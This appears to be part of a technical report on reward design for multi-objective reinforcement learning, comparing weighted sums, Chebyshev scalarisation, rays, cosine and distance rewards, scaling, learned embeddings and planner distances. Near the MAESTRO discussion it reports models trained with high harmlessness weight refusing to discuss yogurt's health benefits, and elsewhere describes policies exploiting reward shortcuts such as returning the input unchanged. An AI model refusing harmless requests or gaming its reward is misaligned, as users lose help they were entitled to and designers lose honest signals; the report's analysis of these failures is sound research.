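More varied sampling helps only if some output can meet the request, and often none can. For example, a user may ask for a summary that is thorough and very short. Past a certain point, improving one attribute makes the other worse, and the reward determines which one the policy learns to favor.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies such conflicts. In its standard setting, each outcome has a vector of scores, and higher is better for every score. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other reachable outcome is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. These outcomes form the Pareto front. A request for a set amount of change differs because overshooting the target is also an error. But if the target lies beyond the front, the policy must likewise compromise between scores.

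### A request just out of reach

Suppose a policy can change a text's formality by x and its simplicity by y only if x² + y² ≤ 1. The user asks for (0.9, 0.8), which has length 1.20 and so lies outside the reachable disc. The table compares four reachable changes. All calculations in this section without a named source were made for this reference.

| Change | Distance to target | Cosine | Inner product | Cutoffs met (x ≥ 0.9, y ≥ 0.8) |
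|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.66) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 |
| (0.09, 0.08) | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.43) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1 |
| (0.9, −0.4) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 1 |

The distance reward is highest at (0.75, 0.66), about a sixth short of the target on each attribute. The inner product is highest at the same point, but only because the reachable set is a disc centred on zero change. The cosine reward is equally high at every reachable point on the ray towards the target, including (0.09, 0.08), so a policy trained on it may never move far enough for the two attributes to compete.

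Counting how many cutoffs a text meets produces the worst compromise. Raising formality by 0.9 limits the gain in simplicity to 0.44, and raising simplicity by 0.8 limits the gain in formality to 0.6, so no text can pass both checks. The balanced change passes neither and scores 0, while the last change in the table scores 1 even though it makes the text harder to read. If the reward requires both checks, every output scores 0. Lowering both cutoffs to 0.7 would let a text pass both, but the designer has to know roughly where the front is to choose that number.

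Distance can also give lopsided results. Suppose instead that formality can rise by up to 1 regardless of simplicity, but simplicity can rise by at most 0.2. The nearest reachable point to the target is then (0.9, 0.2). The furthest reachable point that keeps the requested proportions is (0.225, 0.2), which gives up three quarters of the formality. A user who values each attribute for its own sake would probably prefer the first point. The second may be better for a robot told to walk diagonally, because the wrong proportions would send it in the wrong direction.

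### Why weighted sums miss dents in the front

The most common way to handle conflicting objectives is to reward a weighted sum of them. This is an inner-product reward with a vector of weights in place of the requested change. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for aligning language models with several objectives still either combine the rewards into one number or use multiple models.

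With two objectives, outcomes with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. The best outcome is the last one that the line touches as it moves outwards. Changing the slope of the line can make any point on the Pareto front the last one touched, provided the front bulges outwards everywhere. If the front has a dent, the line always touches one of the rims after the bottom, so no slope selects the bottom as the best outcome.

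Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto-optimal. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced response always scores 0.4 and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced response the best. Moving the first weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best response from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the balanced response scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would be the best for any first weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

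A KL penalty makes the jump more gradual. If the reference policy produces the three original responses equally often, the balanced response gets 16% of the probability with equal weights and a beta of 0.1, and 0.3% with a beta of 0.02.

### Chebyshev scalarisation, rays and target points

Chebyshev scalarisation, a standard alternative to the weighted sum, penalises only the largest weighted shortfall:

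R = −max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on score rᵢ, and z is the ideal point, made up of the best value each score can reach on its own. Usually no single response reaches all of these values. Lines of equal reward have right-angled corners that can fit into a dent, so a response there can get the highest reward. In the example above, the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights on the gaps, the balanced response gets the highest reward because its largest gap is 0.6, while the other two each have a largest gap of 1.

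Euclidean distance to (1, 1) also favours the balanced response, which is 0.85 from the target, while the extremes are 1 away. But if the balanced response scored only (0.2, 0.2), its distance would be 1.13 and the reward would favour the extremes, while Chebyshev scalarisation would still choose the balanced response. A distance reward can therefore miss responses in a deep dent when the target is far outside the front. With a closer target, such as (0.3, 0.3), it would favour the balanced response again.

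The weakness of Chebyshev scalarisation is that only progress on the worst attribute increases the reward. In the example where simplicity can't rise by more than 0.2, the gap in simplicity is at least 0.6, so with equal weights and (0.9, 0.8) as the reference point, every rise in formality from 0.3 to 0.9 gets the same reward. A common fix is to break such ties by adding a small multiple of the ordinary sum.

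Ray methods instead select the point where a line crosses the front. A ray from the origin fixes the proportions between the scores, while one from the ideal point fixes the proportions between the shortfalls. The same pair of numbers can therefore lead to very different outcomes, depending on the method. The table shows what each method selects for (0.3, 0.7) when the best possible value of each score is 1.

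| Use of (0.3, 0.7) | Bulging front, x² + y² = 1 | Straight front, x + y = 1 | Dented front, (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a sum | (0.39, 0.92) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ray from the origin | (0.39, 0.92) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.18, 0.42) |
| Chebyshev weights | (0.58, 0.82) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.08, 0.61) |
| Target point, by distance | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.08, 0.61) |

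Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 produce a mixed outcome only on the bulging front. The Chebyshev row also gives the result for a ray from the ideal point along which the first shortfall is 7/3 times the second. The target point is inside the bulging front, so the distance reward is highest there, even though both scores could still rise. That is right if the user wants scores of 0.3 and 0.7, but wasteful if those numbers only express a preferred balance.

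### Scoring each output or scoring the average

Whether a dent matters depends on whether the user cares about single outputs or averages. If policies can be mixed freely, the set of reachable averages has no dents. For example, a policy that gives the (1, 0) response half the time and the (0, 1) response the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both scores. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes mixing policies by using one for one episode and another for the next.

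But no single response from that policy is balanced. If the request is (1, 1) and the reward is cosine similarity, each response scores only 0.71, even though the average response, (0.5, 0.5), would score 1.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the two calculations their standard names, scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). SER averages the vectors and then applies the reward formula, while ESR applies the formula to each vector and then averages the results. The two agree for a weighted sum because it is linear. For nonlinear rewards, such as cosine, distance or a threshold, they can favour different policies.

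For squared distance, the difference between the two has a simple form:

average of ‖a − t‖² = ‖average of a − t‖² + total variance of a

SER averages the outputs before scoring them, so it ignores their variance. If the target is (0.5, 0.5), the alternating policy has no error under SER but a squared error of 0.5 under ESR, because every output is about 0.71 from the target.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a starker example. One policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives, and another averages 1 on each. The first is better under scalarised expected returns (SER), yet its scalarised return is zero in every episode. This can happen if the scalarised return is the product of the two objectives' totals and each episode of the first policy yields reward on only one objective.

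The choice between ESR and SER depends on how people use the policy. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses the example of a treatment that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. ESR suits this case because patients care about their own outcome rather than the average. SER suits cases where results accumulate over many uses, a condition that *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) takes from the 2014 survey. For example, a company might accept some long replies and some short ones if it only needs to control its total output.

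GRPO usually follows ESR, since it scores each response before averaging. The distance penalty of He and colleagues follows SER, because it compares the model's average scores with the preference vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that in tasks with many steps, a nonlinear reward on the total doesn't split into present and future parts. Under ESR, this invalidates the Bellman equation, which many algorithms use to estimate future reward. The problem matters less for text when only the finished response earns a reward.

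Robot rewards often use a third order, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls returns of scalarised rewards. This order applies the formula at every time step and adds up the results. Suppose a robot with a commanded speed of 1 metre per second alternates between 0.5 and 1.5. Under the velocity kernel with s = 0.25, it earns 0.37 at every step, so the stepwise version rewards steady walking. A kernel applied to its average speed over the whole episode would give it the maximum reward, because that version only requires the robot to cover the right distance.

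### Cones around a preferred trade-off

*Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (Roy, Bacon and colleagues, 2023) uses a cosine to decide which outputs can earn any reward. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds an object, here a molecule, piece by piece and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. The two main objectives are how drug-like the molecule is and its predicted binding to a protein, both scaled from about 0 to 1.

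The "direction" here is a ray from the origin of the score space. A molecule qualifies if the cosine similarity between its score vector and this ray is at least 0.98, which means the angle between them is at most about 11 degrees. The reward is the sum of the molecule's scores if it qualifies and zero otherwise. Halving all of a qualifying molecule's scores halves its reward, so the reward also depends on magnitude, which cosine similarity does not measure.

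To keep molecules away from the edge, Roy and colleagues multiply the sum by a power of the cosine that falls from 1 at the centre to 0.2 at the edge. With their settings the exponent is about 80, so the reward for a molecule 5 degrees off centre is 74% of the sum.

They compared this with a GFlowNet trained on weighted sums. They set the reward to zero in chosen regions of the score space to create fronts of different shapes. In the table, control is the correlation between the requested vector and the resulting scores, and evenness measures how uniformly the molecules spread along the front. Higher is better for both.

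| Front | Control, weights | Control, cone | Evenness, weights | Evenness, cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.905 | 0.967 | 2.17 | 2.47 |
| Restricted, bulging | 0.673 | 0.953 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| One dent | 0.830 | 0.926 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Several dents | 0.700 | 0.946 | 1.87 | 2.38 |

On dented fronts, the weighted sums produced mostly molecules near the extremes, as expected from the geometry. They still produced a few in the middle, so the two methods scored about the same on a measure that uses only the molecule closest to each part of the front.

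The control figures favour the cone method for two other reasons. First, Roy and colleagues discarded molecules that landed outside their cone before evaluation, and any molecule inside a narrow cone has roughly the requested proportions. Second, the correlation is calculated as if the weights were requested proportions, which they are not. This may be why the weighted sums had their lowest control score on a front without a dent. The evenness figures are better evidence for the cone.

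A cone that contains no reachable molecule gives every sample a reward of zero. The model then produces all molecules with equal probability, most of them useless. To address this, Roy and colleagues keep a table of directions. After a quarter of training, they sample a direction only a tenth as often if no molecule has come close to it. They also relabel some failures with a direction that the molecule did match, as in hindsight experience replay. With four objectives, the cone method kept a control score of 0.893, against 0.612 for weighted sums. But the table grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

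*Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets* (Steinberg, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2025) separates direction from quality more fully. The direction is a vector of length 1 pointing from a chosen reference point to an outcome. One classifier predicts whether a design is Pareto-optimal among those seen so far, and another predicts whether it matches the requested direction. The generator learns to satisfy both. Because the first classifier doesn't add up scores, it has no built-in bias toward the rims of a dent in the Pareto front.

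### Rays from the ideal point

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies rays to language models, but uses them to select training data instead of computing a reward. Each ray, or "direction", starts at the ideal point, which combines the dataset's highest score for each objective. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, a preference of (0.3, 0.7) gives a ray from (1, 1) through (0.3, 0.7). For two objectives, this ray matches the Chebyshev row in the earlier table. The paper describes points on a ray as having rewards in a fixed ratio, but the fixed ratio is between their shortfalls from the ideal point.

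For each preference, they take responses on or near the dataset's Pareto front and pick the 100 closest to the ray by Euclidean distance. They fine-tune a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on these, then on 50 more chosen the same way from newly generated responses. Choosing only responses near the front ensures quality, and choosing those closest to the ray sets the balance between objectives.

On a task where harmlessness trades off against helpfulness, ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.753. Hypervolume is the size of the region of score space that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a reference point with poor scores. The next best method, Rewards-in-Context, writes target scores into the prompt and reached 0.633. Reinforcement learning on weighted sums reached 0.378.

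Gu and colleagues also found that 31% to 50% of the responses from most competing methods were repetitive or extremely short, compared with 7% for ParetoHqD. They attribute this to weighted sums, which can give very different responses the same score and so send the model conflicting signals. Their ablation doesn't support this explanation well, because the rate was 6.7% when they selected the same small number of first-stage examples by weighted sum and 6.1% when they selected them by ray. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a small, high-quality dataset.

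The evidence on coverage is better. Weighted sums selected examples that were more scattered and overlapped more between preferences. Gu and colleagues also constructed a subset of the data with a dent in its front, and weighted sums selected nothing from inside the dent. The original dataset has a bulging front, so this test doesn't show how often dents occur in practice.

### Directions that are really weights

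In other work on language models, a "direction" is a list of weights. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, introduced an influential early example called Directional Preference Alignment. A user specifies a vector of length 1, such as (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity, and the reward is

R = 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity

With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, adding one point of verbosity lowers the reward unless helpfulness rises by at least 0.75 points. The weights define this trade-off, not a target ratio between the scores. Fixing the weight vector's length at 1 keeps the scale of the reward similar across users but doesn't limit how far the scores should move.

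Unreachable targets were one reason for choosing weights over target scores. SteerLM, an earlier method, puts the desired scores in the prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that a user could ask it to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. This may be impossible, and the model would then behave unpredictably. With weights, there is always a best response among those the model can produce, but the user can no longer specify how long the summary should be.

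For each prompt, they generated 16 responses for each of five directions, kept the highest-reward response for each direction, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on those responses. After four rounds, their model offered better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM, according to the reward model used in training. When GPT-4-turbo judged the responses, the model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with a model trained by ordinary DPO.

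A request may also be out of reach only because training covered it poorly. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this without retraining. The method samples five weight vectors within 30 degrees of the user's, generates one response for each, and chooses the response with the highest inner product with the user's original weights. The angle is between weight vectors, not between a result and a target. The baseline generates five responses from the original weights and chooses among them in the same way.

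They tested weight vectors from 10 to 45 degrees away from pure helpfulness. With Wang and colleagues' model on one dataset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's response 55% of the time at 10 degrees and 69% at 45 degrees. By the paper's formula, these weights reward verbosity, but Wang and colleagues trained only with weights that ignored or penalised it. The larger gain at 45 degrees therefore fits the idea that nearby weights that are more familiar to the model produce better candidates, though some of the gain may come from more varied candidates. For a model trained with DPO, the rate stayed between 51% and 55% at every angle.

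MAESTRO, the method in Lee and colleagues' October 2026 paper, still trains on weighted sums but changes how often different weights appear in training. Before each update, it estimates which weights the current policy performs worst on and makes them more likely to appear. This is meant to avoid choosing a fixed mix of weights in advance. In the paper's tests, a mix concentrated on balanced weights was the best of three fixed options for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for humour against helpfulness.

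With Llama-2-7B, MAESTRO reached a hypervolume of 10.6 on harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.5 for the best competing method in the main comparison. On the weightings where each method performed worst, MAESTRO scored 0.76 against 0.41. It took 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 102 for a separate model for each of eleven weightings.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee covers only the part of the front that weighted sums can reach. They note that this is the whole front if policies can be mixed freely, but that a single network only approximates this condition. Their results also illustrate how an inner product keeps rewarding further increases in a score. With a high weight on harmlessness, models trained on one dataset refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer rewarded these refusals, while a second scorer, not used in training,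 penalised them.

It is hard to say whether rays or weights work better for language models, because MAESTRO's main comparison doesn't include ParetoHqD and the two papers rank their shared competitors differently. ParetoHqD reports a much higher hypervolume for Rewards-in-Context than for Rewarded Soups, which blends the parameters of models trained on single objectives (0.633 against 0.361). MAESTRO reports the reverse order (6.6 against 8.8, on a different scale). Both papers use the same base model, but these figures come from different datasets. Both also plot average scores for each preference, so a balanced point on their fronts could come from balanced responses or from a mixture of extreme ones.

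## How scaling, origin and learned embeddings change the reward

Like the hypervolumes in the previous section, most rewards depend on the scales of the attributes. Changing an attribute's units, or the point that counts as zero, can change which output scores best even if the formula stays the same. Figures in this section without a named source were calculated for this report.

### What each reward survives

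The table shows how recoding the result and the target in the same way affects each reward. The cosine and inner product here use scores measured from zero, while the sign test uses changes in score from a starting text.

| Recoding | Distance | Cosine | Inner product | Cutoffs and bands | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all attributes by the same positive number | Same ranking | Unchanged | Same ranking | Unchanged if the cutoffs move too | Unchanged |
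| Multiply one attribute by a positive number | Changes | Changes | Changes | Unchanged if its cutoffs move too | Unchanged |
| Move the zero of one attribute | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | Unchanged if its cutoffs move too | Unchanged |
| Apply any increasing function to one attribute | Changes | Changes | Changes | Unchanged if its cutoffs move too | Unchanged |

Changing the scale can affect training even when the ranking stays the same. Moving from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies the plain distance by 100 and the squared distance by 10,000, which has the same effect as dividing beta by 100 or 10,000, respectively. GRPO's normalisation cancels this rescaling. A kernel also needs a new width.

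Rescaling a single attribute can reverse a ranking. On the rescaled axes that Chang and colleagues use, 0.1 is about one school grade of reading difficulty or 143 words of length. Suppose a user wants a text three grades easier and 143 words shorter. One rewrite reaches the right grade but cuts only 113 words, while another cuts 143 words but leaves the grade unchanged. On the rescaled axes, the first is 0.02 from the target and the second is 0.30. In raw grades and words, the distances are 30 and 3, so the second rewrite is closer. Cosine similarity also depends on the scaling, and the second rewrite scores 0.32 on the rescaled axes but 0.9998 in raw units. A policy trained on raw units would learn almost nothing about reading difficulty.

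Threshold rewards avoid this because they depend only on which side of a cutoff a score is on. A band from 900 to 1,100 words accepts the same texts if the designer switches to the logarithm of the word count, although the target of 1,000 is then no longer exactly in the middle.

### Where zero lies

Suppose people rate texts from 1 to 5 for warmth and directness. The next table shows the cosine with the origin at 0 and with the origin at 3, the scale's midpoint.

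| Result | Target | Cosine from 0 | Cosine from 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (5, 1) | 0.83 | undefined | 2.83 |
| (2, 4) | (4, 2) | 0.80 | −1.00 | 2.83 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 2.24 |
| (5, 1) | (4, 2) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the user wanted a very warm and very indirect text, but a text that is neutral on both attributes still scores 0.83. In the second row, the text reverses the requested profile and scores 0.80. Both scores are high because every rating is positive, so all the vectors lie in the same quadrant. With two attributes on this scale, the cosine cannot fall below 0.38.

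The last two rows show that the choice of zero also affects which output gets the higher cosine similarity. For a target of (4, 2), a cold and very indirect text scores higher than one that is slightly too warm and slightly too indirect when the scales are measured from 0, but lower when they are measured from 3. The distances are the same in both cases.

In rewriting tasks, measuring changes from the starting text makes that text the origin, so the scale's own zero cancels out. Tasks that generate a text from nothing have no starting text, so the designer has to choose an origin, as with the rays from the origin and from the ideal point in the previous section.

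### Standardising and clipping

A common remedy is to standardise each attribute by subtracting its average over a set of reference texts and dividing by its standard deviation. An average text then scores zero on every attribute, and one unit is a typical difference between texts.

Standardising makes each attribute's weight depend on the choice of reference texts instead of the choice of units. If reading grade has a standard deviation of 1 in a collection of children's stories and 3 in a mixed collection, a one-grade miss adds nine times as much squared distance when the designer standardises on the stories. Spread is also a poor guide to importance. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies an attribute that hardly varies, along with any noise in its scorer.

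Chang and colleagues instead scale by the range that covers the middle 95% of their source texts, which for a bell-shaped attribute means dividing by about four standard deviations. Their clipping protects the reward from extreme scores but can hide an overshoot. Suppose a text starts at a difficulty of 0.2, and the user asks for 0.3 more formality and 0.2 less difficulty. If a rewrite gets the formality right but lowers difficulty by 0.6, its difficulty score is clipped from -0.4 to 0. The measured change then matches the request exactly, so the rewrite gets a perfect score under the distance and cosine rewards and passes any tolerance.

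### Correlated attributes

Standardising treats each attribute separately, so it doesn't correct for overlap between them. If a designer includes two readability formulas that mostly agree, squared distance counts an error in readability twice. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D² = (a − t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − t)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each attribute varies in the reference texts and how much each pair varies together. For two standardised attributes with errors e₁ and e₂ and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

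D² = (e₁² − 2ρ e₁e₂ + e₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

When two readability formulas correlate at 0.95, an error of 1 on both gives a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 1.03, compared with a squared Euclidean distance of 2. D² counts the shared error about once, as intended. But it also penalizes disagreement between the two formulas 20 times as heavily as squared Euclidean distance does, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

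The correction can hide a side effect when the attributes are correlated but the user cares about each of them. Suppose difficulty and formality have a correlation of 0.6, and the user asks for harder text with the same formality. If the policy overshoots on difficulty by one standard deviation and leaves formality unchanged, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.25. If formality also rises by one standard deviation, the distance falls to 1.12, so the unwanted change earns a higher reward. This happens because harder texts in the reference set tend to be more formal, and the formula gives a smaller penalty to errors that follow this pattern. If the policy instead falls short on difficulty by one standard deviation, it earns the highest reward by making the text 0.6 standard deviations less formal.

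Whitening, a related step, makes the attributes uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Cain (2026) explains in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that the cosine after whitening corresponds to an angle under the Mahalanobis metric. For the same request, a response that raises difficulty and formality equally scores 0.71 under the plain cosine, as does one that raises difficulty and lowers formality by the same amount. After whitening, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.89. The whitened cosine therefore penalises the side effect that models tend to produce more heavily than the plain cosine does, and penalises the opposite side effect less. Cain's formula for Σ doesn't subtract the average first, so it corrects scale and correlation but doesn't move the origin.

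### Embeddings have no fixed axes

With named attributes, a designer can at least ask whether one grade should count as much as 143 words. Learned embeddings describe a text or image by hundreds of coordinates, and usually no single coordinate measures a named attribute, so the designer has no similar way to judge how much each one should count.

Cain shows that the coordinates of a network's internal vectors can change without affecting its predictions. If a layer outputs a vector h and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the product unchanged. The network makes the same predictions, but the angles between its internal vectors can change. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, such a replacement changed the cosine between two images' internal vectors by 0.13 on average.

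It also changed about 16% of the images' nearest neighbours, counting ten per image. Cain gives a figure of roughly 28%, which comes from subtracting the overlap of 0.72 from 1. But that overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, so subtracting it from 1 overstates the share that changed.

Cain inserted these recodings by hand. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) finds that ordinary training can allow similar recodings, which make cosines arbitrary even where inner products are unique. The models it studies factor a table of data, such as users' film ratings, into one vector per user and one per film. Tripling the first coordinate of every film vector and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by three leaves all predicted ratings the same, but it raises the cosine between two films at (1, 1) and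 (1, −1) from 0 to 0.8.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the fault lies in the training objective, because nothing in it constrains the angles. Forcing every embedding to have length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch coordinates. It also removes much of the choice between formulas, because for two vectors of length 1

‖a − t‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, t)

When both vectors have unit length, the negative squared distance is twice the cosine minus 2, so GRPO computes identical advantages from either. The usefulness of the reward then depends on whether the angles reflect what the user wants.

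### Cosine rewards on text embeddings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a cosine reward to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. A frozen encoder turns the output and a reference text into vectors of length 1. Their cosine s then goes through a floor τ:

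R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s is above τ, and 0 otherwise

The floor τ is meant to match the similarity the model reaches after a short round of supervised training, which averaged 0.56 on translation. With τ at this value, a cosine of 0.72 would become a reward of 0.36.

If this were the only reward, subtracting τ and dividing by 1 − τ would change nothing in a GRPO group whose outputs are all above the floor τ, because GRPO normalises the rewards. Outputs below the floor all tie at zero, as they would under a one-sided threshold. Zhang and colleagues also add a second reward, and with τ at 0.56, dividing by 1 − τ makes differences in similarity 2.3 times as large relative to that reward.

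The second reward checks that the output uses a single script. The encoder is multilingual, so a half-Tibetan, half-Chinese sentence can be close to the reference in meaning. Without the check, the model often wrote such mixtures during training. When the reward combined similarity with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, training ended at a similarity of 0.23 without the check and 0.62 with it. With similarity and the check but no BLEU, it reached 0.72. The experiment has no version without the floor, so the floor's contribution is unknown.

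On translation, the model trained with supervision on all the data reached a cosine similarity of 0.83, higher than the model trained to raise cosine similarity. A language-model judge also preferred the supervised model's translations, by 59% to 34%. For headlines, where many answers are acceptable, the judge preferred those of the cosine-trained model, by 51% to 35%.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for training language models that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The model writes five tokens from a point in a document, and the reward compares the model's hidden states for these tokens (the internal vectors it computes for each one) with those for the real continuation. The table shows average scores on twelve tasks with long inputs.

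| Reward | LaCT, 760 million parameters | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token match | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Cosine plus exact match | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Negative Euclidean distance | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Cosine | 16.9 | 17.0 |

All four are within half a point of each other, while supervised training on the same kind of data scored 13.5 and 15.7. When the models trained on the test input itself, exact match beat the cosine, 18.0 to 17.5 and 17.9 to 17.6. Hwang and colleagues suggest that memorising the given text matters more in that setting. They attribute the near-tie between cosine and distance to one rising whenever the other falls. This holds if the hidden states all have about the same length, but not in general.

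Their examples also show that cosine similarity can be a coarse measure. When the real continuation is "loved every minute of it", the model's "enjoyed every minute of it" scores 0.96 and "would not recommend it at" scores 0.46. Most of the unrelated continuations score between 0.42 and 0.57. When the real continuation is "screen washer fluid are", replacing "fluid" with "software" scores 0.92, while "screen washer fluids" scores 0.82. The reward compares the two texts token by token, so an output with the wrong noun in the right position can score higher than one with the right noun and a different ending.

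GRPO subtracts the group average, so a baseline of about 0.5 would cancel out if it were the same for every output. But Hwang and colleagues generate one continuation at each of eight points in a document and compare these with each other. A continuation at a point where any plausible text resembles the real one gets a higher advantage for reasons unrelated to its quality. One way to remove a shared component is to subtract a starting embedding, as in the directional loss for images.

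### Distances inside world models

The clearest evidence on learned spaces comes from studies of planners. A planner uses a world model, like Director's, to predict where each of many candidate action sequences would lead, and picks the one whose predicted state is closest to the goal. These studies use distance to the goal to choose actions rather than to train a policy, but like a reward, it has to rank outcomes correctly.

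*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested five frozen image encoders on robot-arm tasks, using a planner that predicts five steps ahead. It measured each score's range, meaning how far away a goal could be before the score stopped ranking an expert's actions above at least 90% of random ones. Across 421 matched goal settings, cosine and squared Euclidean scoring had the same range for four of the encoders, and squared Euclidean had a shorter range for the fifth. Changing the encoder made more difference. For goals twenty steps away, 21% of random action sequences scored better than the expert's when using the best encoder and 52% when using the worst, where 50% is chance.

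Distant goals remained hard to reach even with better coordinates. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from the goal, but success still fell from 92% to 41% as the goal moved from five to twenty steps away. A distance score penalises detours, and reaching a distant goal can require one, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping.

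*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler case, in which a dot has to move between two rooms through a doorway. The model, LeWorldModel, describes each image by 192 coordinates. In one example, squared distance in these coordinates ranked positions accurately if they were within 12 pixels of the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against the true path length. Over the whole map the correlation was −0.17, and some places far from the goal scored better than their surroundings, so the planner got stuck there.

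Their fix uses Euclidean distance only between close neighbours, where it is reliable. They link each stored state to its close neighbours and measure the shortest route through these links. Without retraining, success on the most distant goals rose from 27% to 95%. The gains were smaller on tasks that involve pushing or grasping objects, for example from 13% to 28%.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scaling problem in the same model and task. A linear formula could recover the dot's position from the 192 coordinates almost perfectly, but the directions that encode position made up only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance to the goal. Planning succeeded 1.7% of the time with the full squared distance and 90.8% of the time with the squared distance in those directions alone.

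Standardising doesn't solve this. If all 192 directions counted equally, the two that carry position would still contribute only about 1%. On a separate test with distant goals, Li and colleagues obtained these success rates:

| Score | Success |
|---|---|
| Squared distance | 7.0% |
| Squared distance, standardised | 3.3% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance, fitted to true path lengths | 21.3% |
| Learned estimate of the number of steps between two states | 97.0% |

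The two explanations are compatible. Large variations unrelated to position can bend the space that the dot's states occupy, but states that are close together in that space still tend to be close on the map.

In high dimensions, distant states all look about equally far away. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) call this distance concentration in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*. For two unrelated vectors with d independent Gaussian coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/d) of its average, which is 100% for two coordinates and 10% for 192. Cosine similarity has the same problem. With 192 coordinates, it stays within about 0.07 of zero for most unrelated pairs. Zhao and colleagues learn a second space for long-range planning, and their system reaches 69.5% of the most distant goals across five tasks, compared with 38.6% for LeWorldModel. The second space accounts for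 only part of this gain, because they also changed the training and the planner.

Li and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence that a poor space can matter more than the formula, because they kept squared distance and changed only the directions it covered. The formula can still matter a great deal when the coordinates are good. Nachum and colleagues' simulated ant used measured positions and did far worse with cosine similarity than with distance. The formula also mattered in Director's learned space, where distance did worse than the rewards based on inner products.

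The scaling problem could easily affect text rewriting too. If formality accounts for 1% of the squared distance between the embeddings of the original sentence and the target, a rewrite that matches the target in everything except formality removes 99% of the error. Encoders trained to place translations of a sentence close together, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, may make formality's share even smaller, because this training treats differences in style between the translations as noise.

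## Detecting which shortcut a policy has learned

A rising reward therefore doesn't show that a policy is doing what the user asked, so the designer has to measure something else. Researchers met this problem early in text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. The simplest shortcut for a model in this task is to return the input, which preserves the meaning perfectly but doesn't change the style.

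### Separate scores, combined for each sentence

*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) scores style change, content preservation and naturalness separately. The paper points out that a model that mainly reconstructs its input scores well on content and possibly on naturalness, with little or no change in style.

Their style measure compares a classifier's probabilities before and after the rewrite, and the score is negative if the text moved away from the target style. For example, a review that goes from 10% to 45% likely to be positive scores 0.35. The older method, which counts outputs that the classifier labels positive, would score it 0. The new measure matched human ratings only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.558 against 0.537.

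Mir and colleagues also ran three models at several settings each. In all three, settings that changed the style more preserved less of the content. Two of the models performed about equally well, but they would have looked very different if one had been tested at a setting that changed the style a little and the other at a setting that changed it a lot. Comparing two rewards at a single beta could mislead in the same way.

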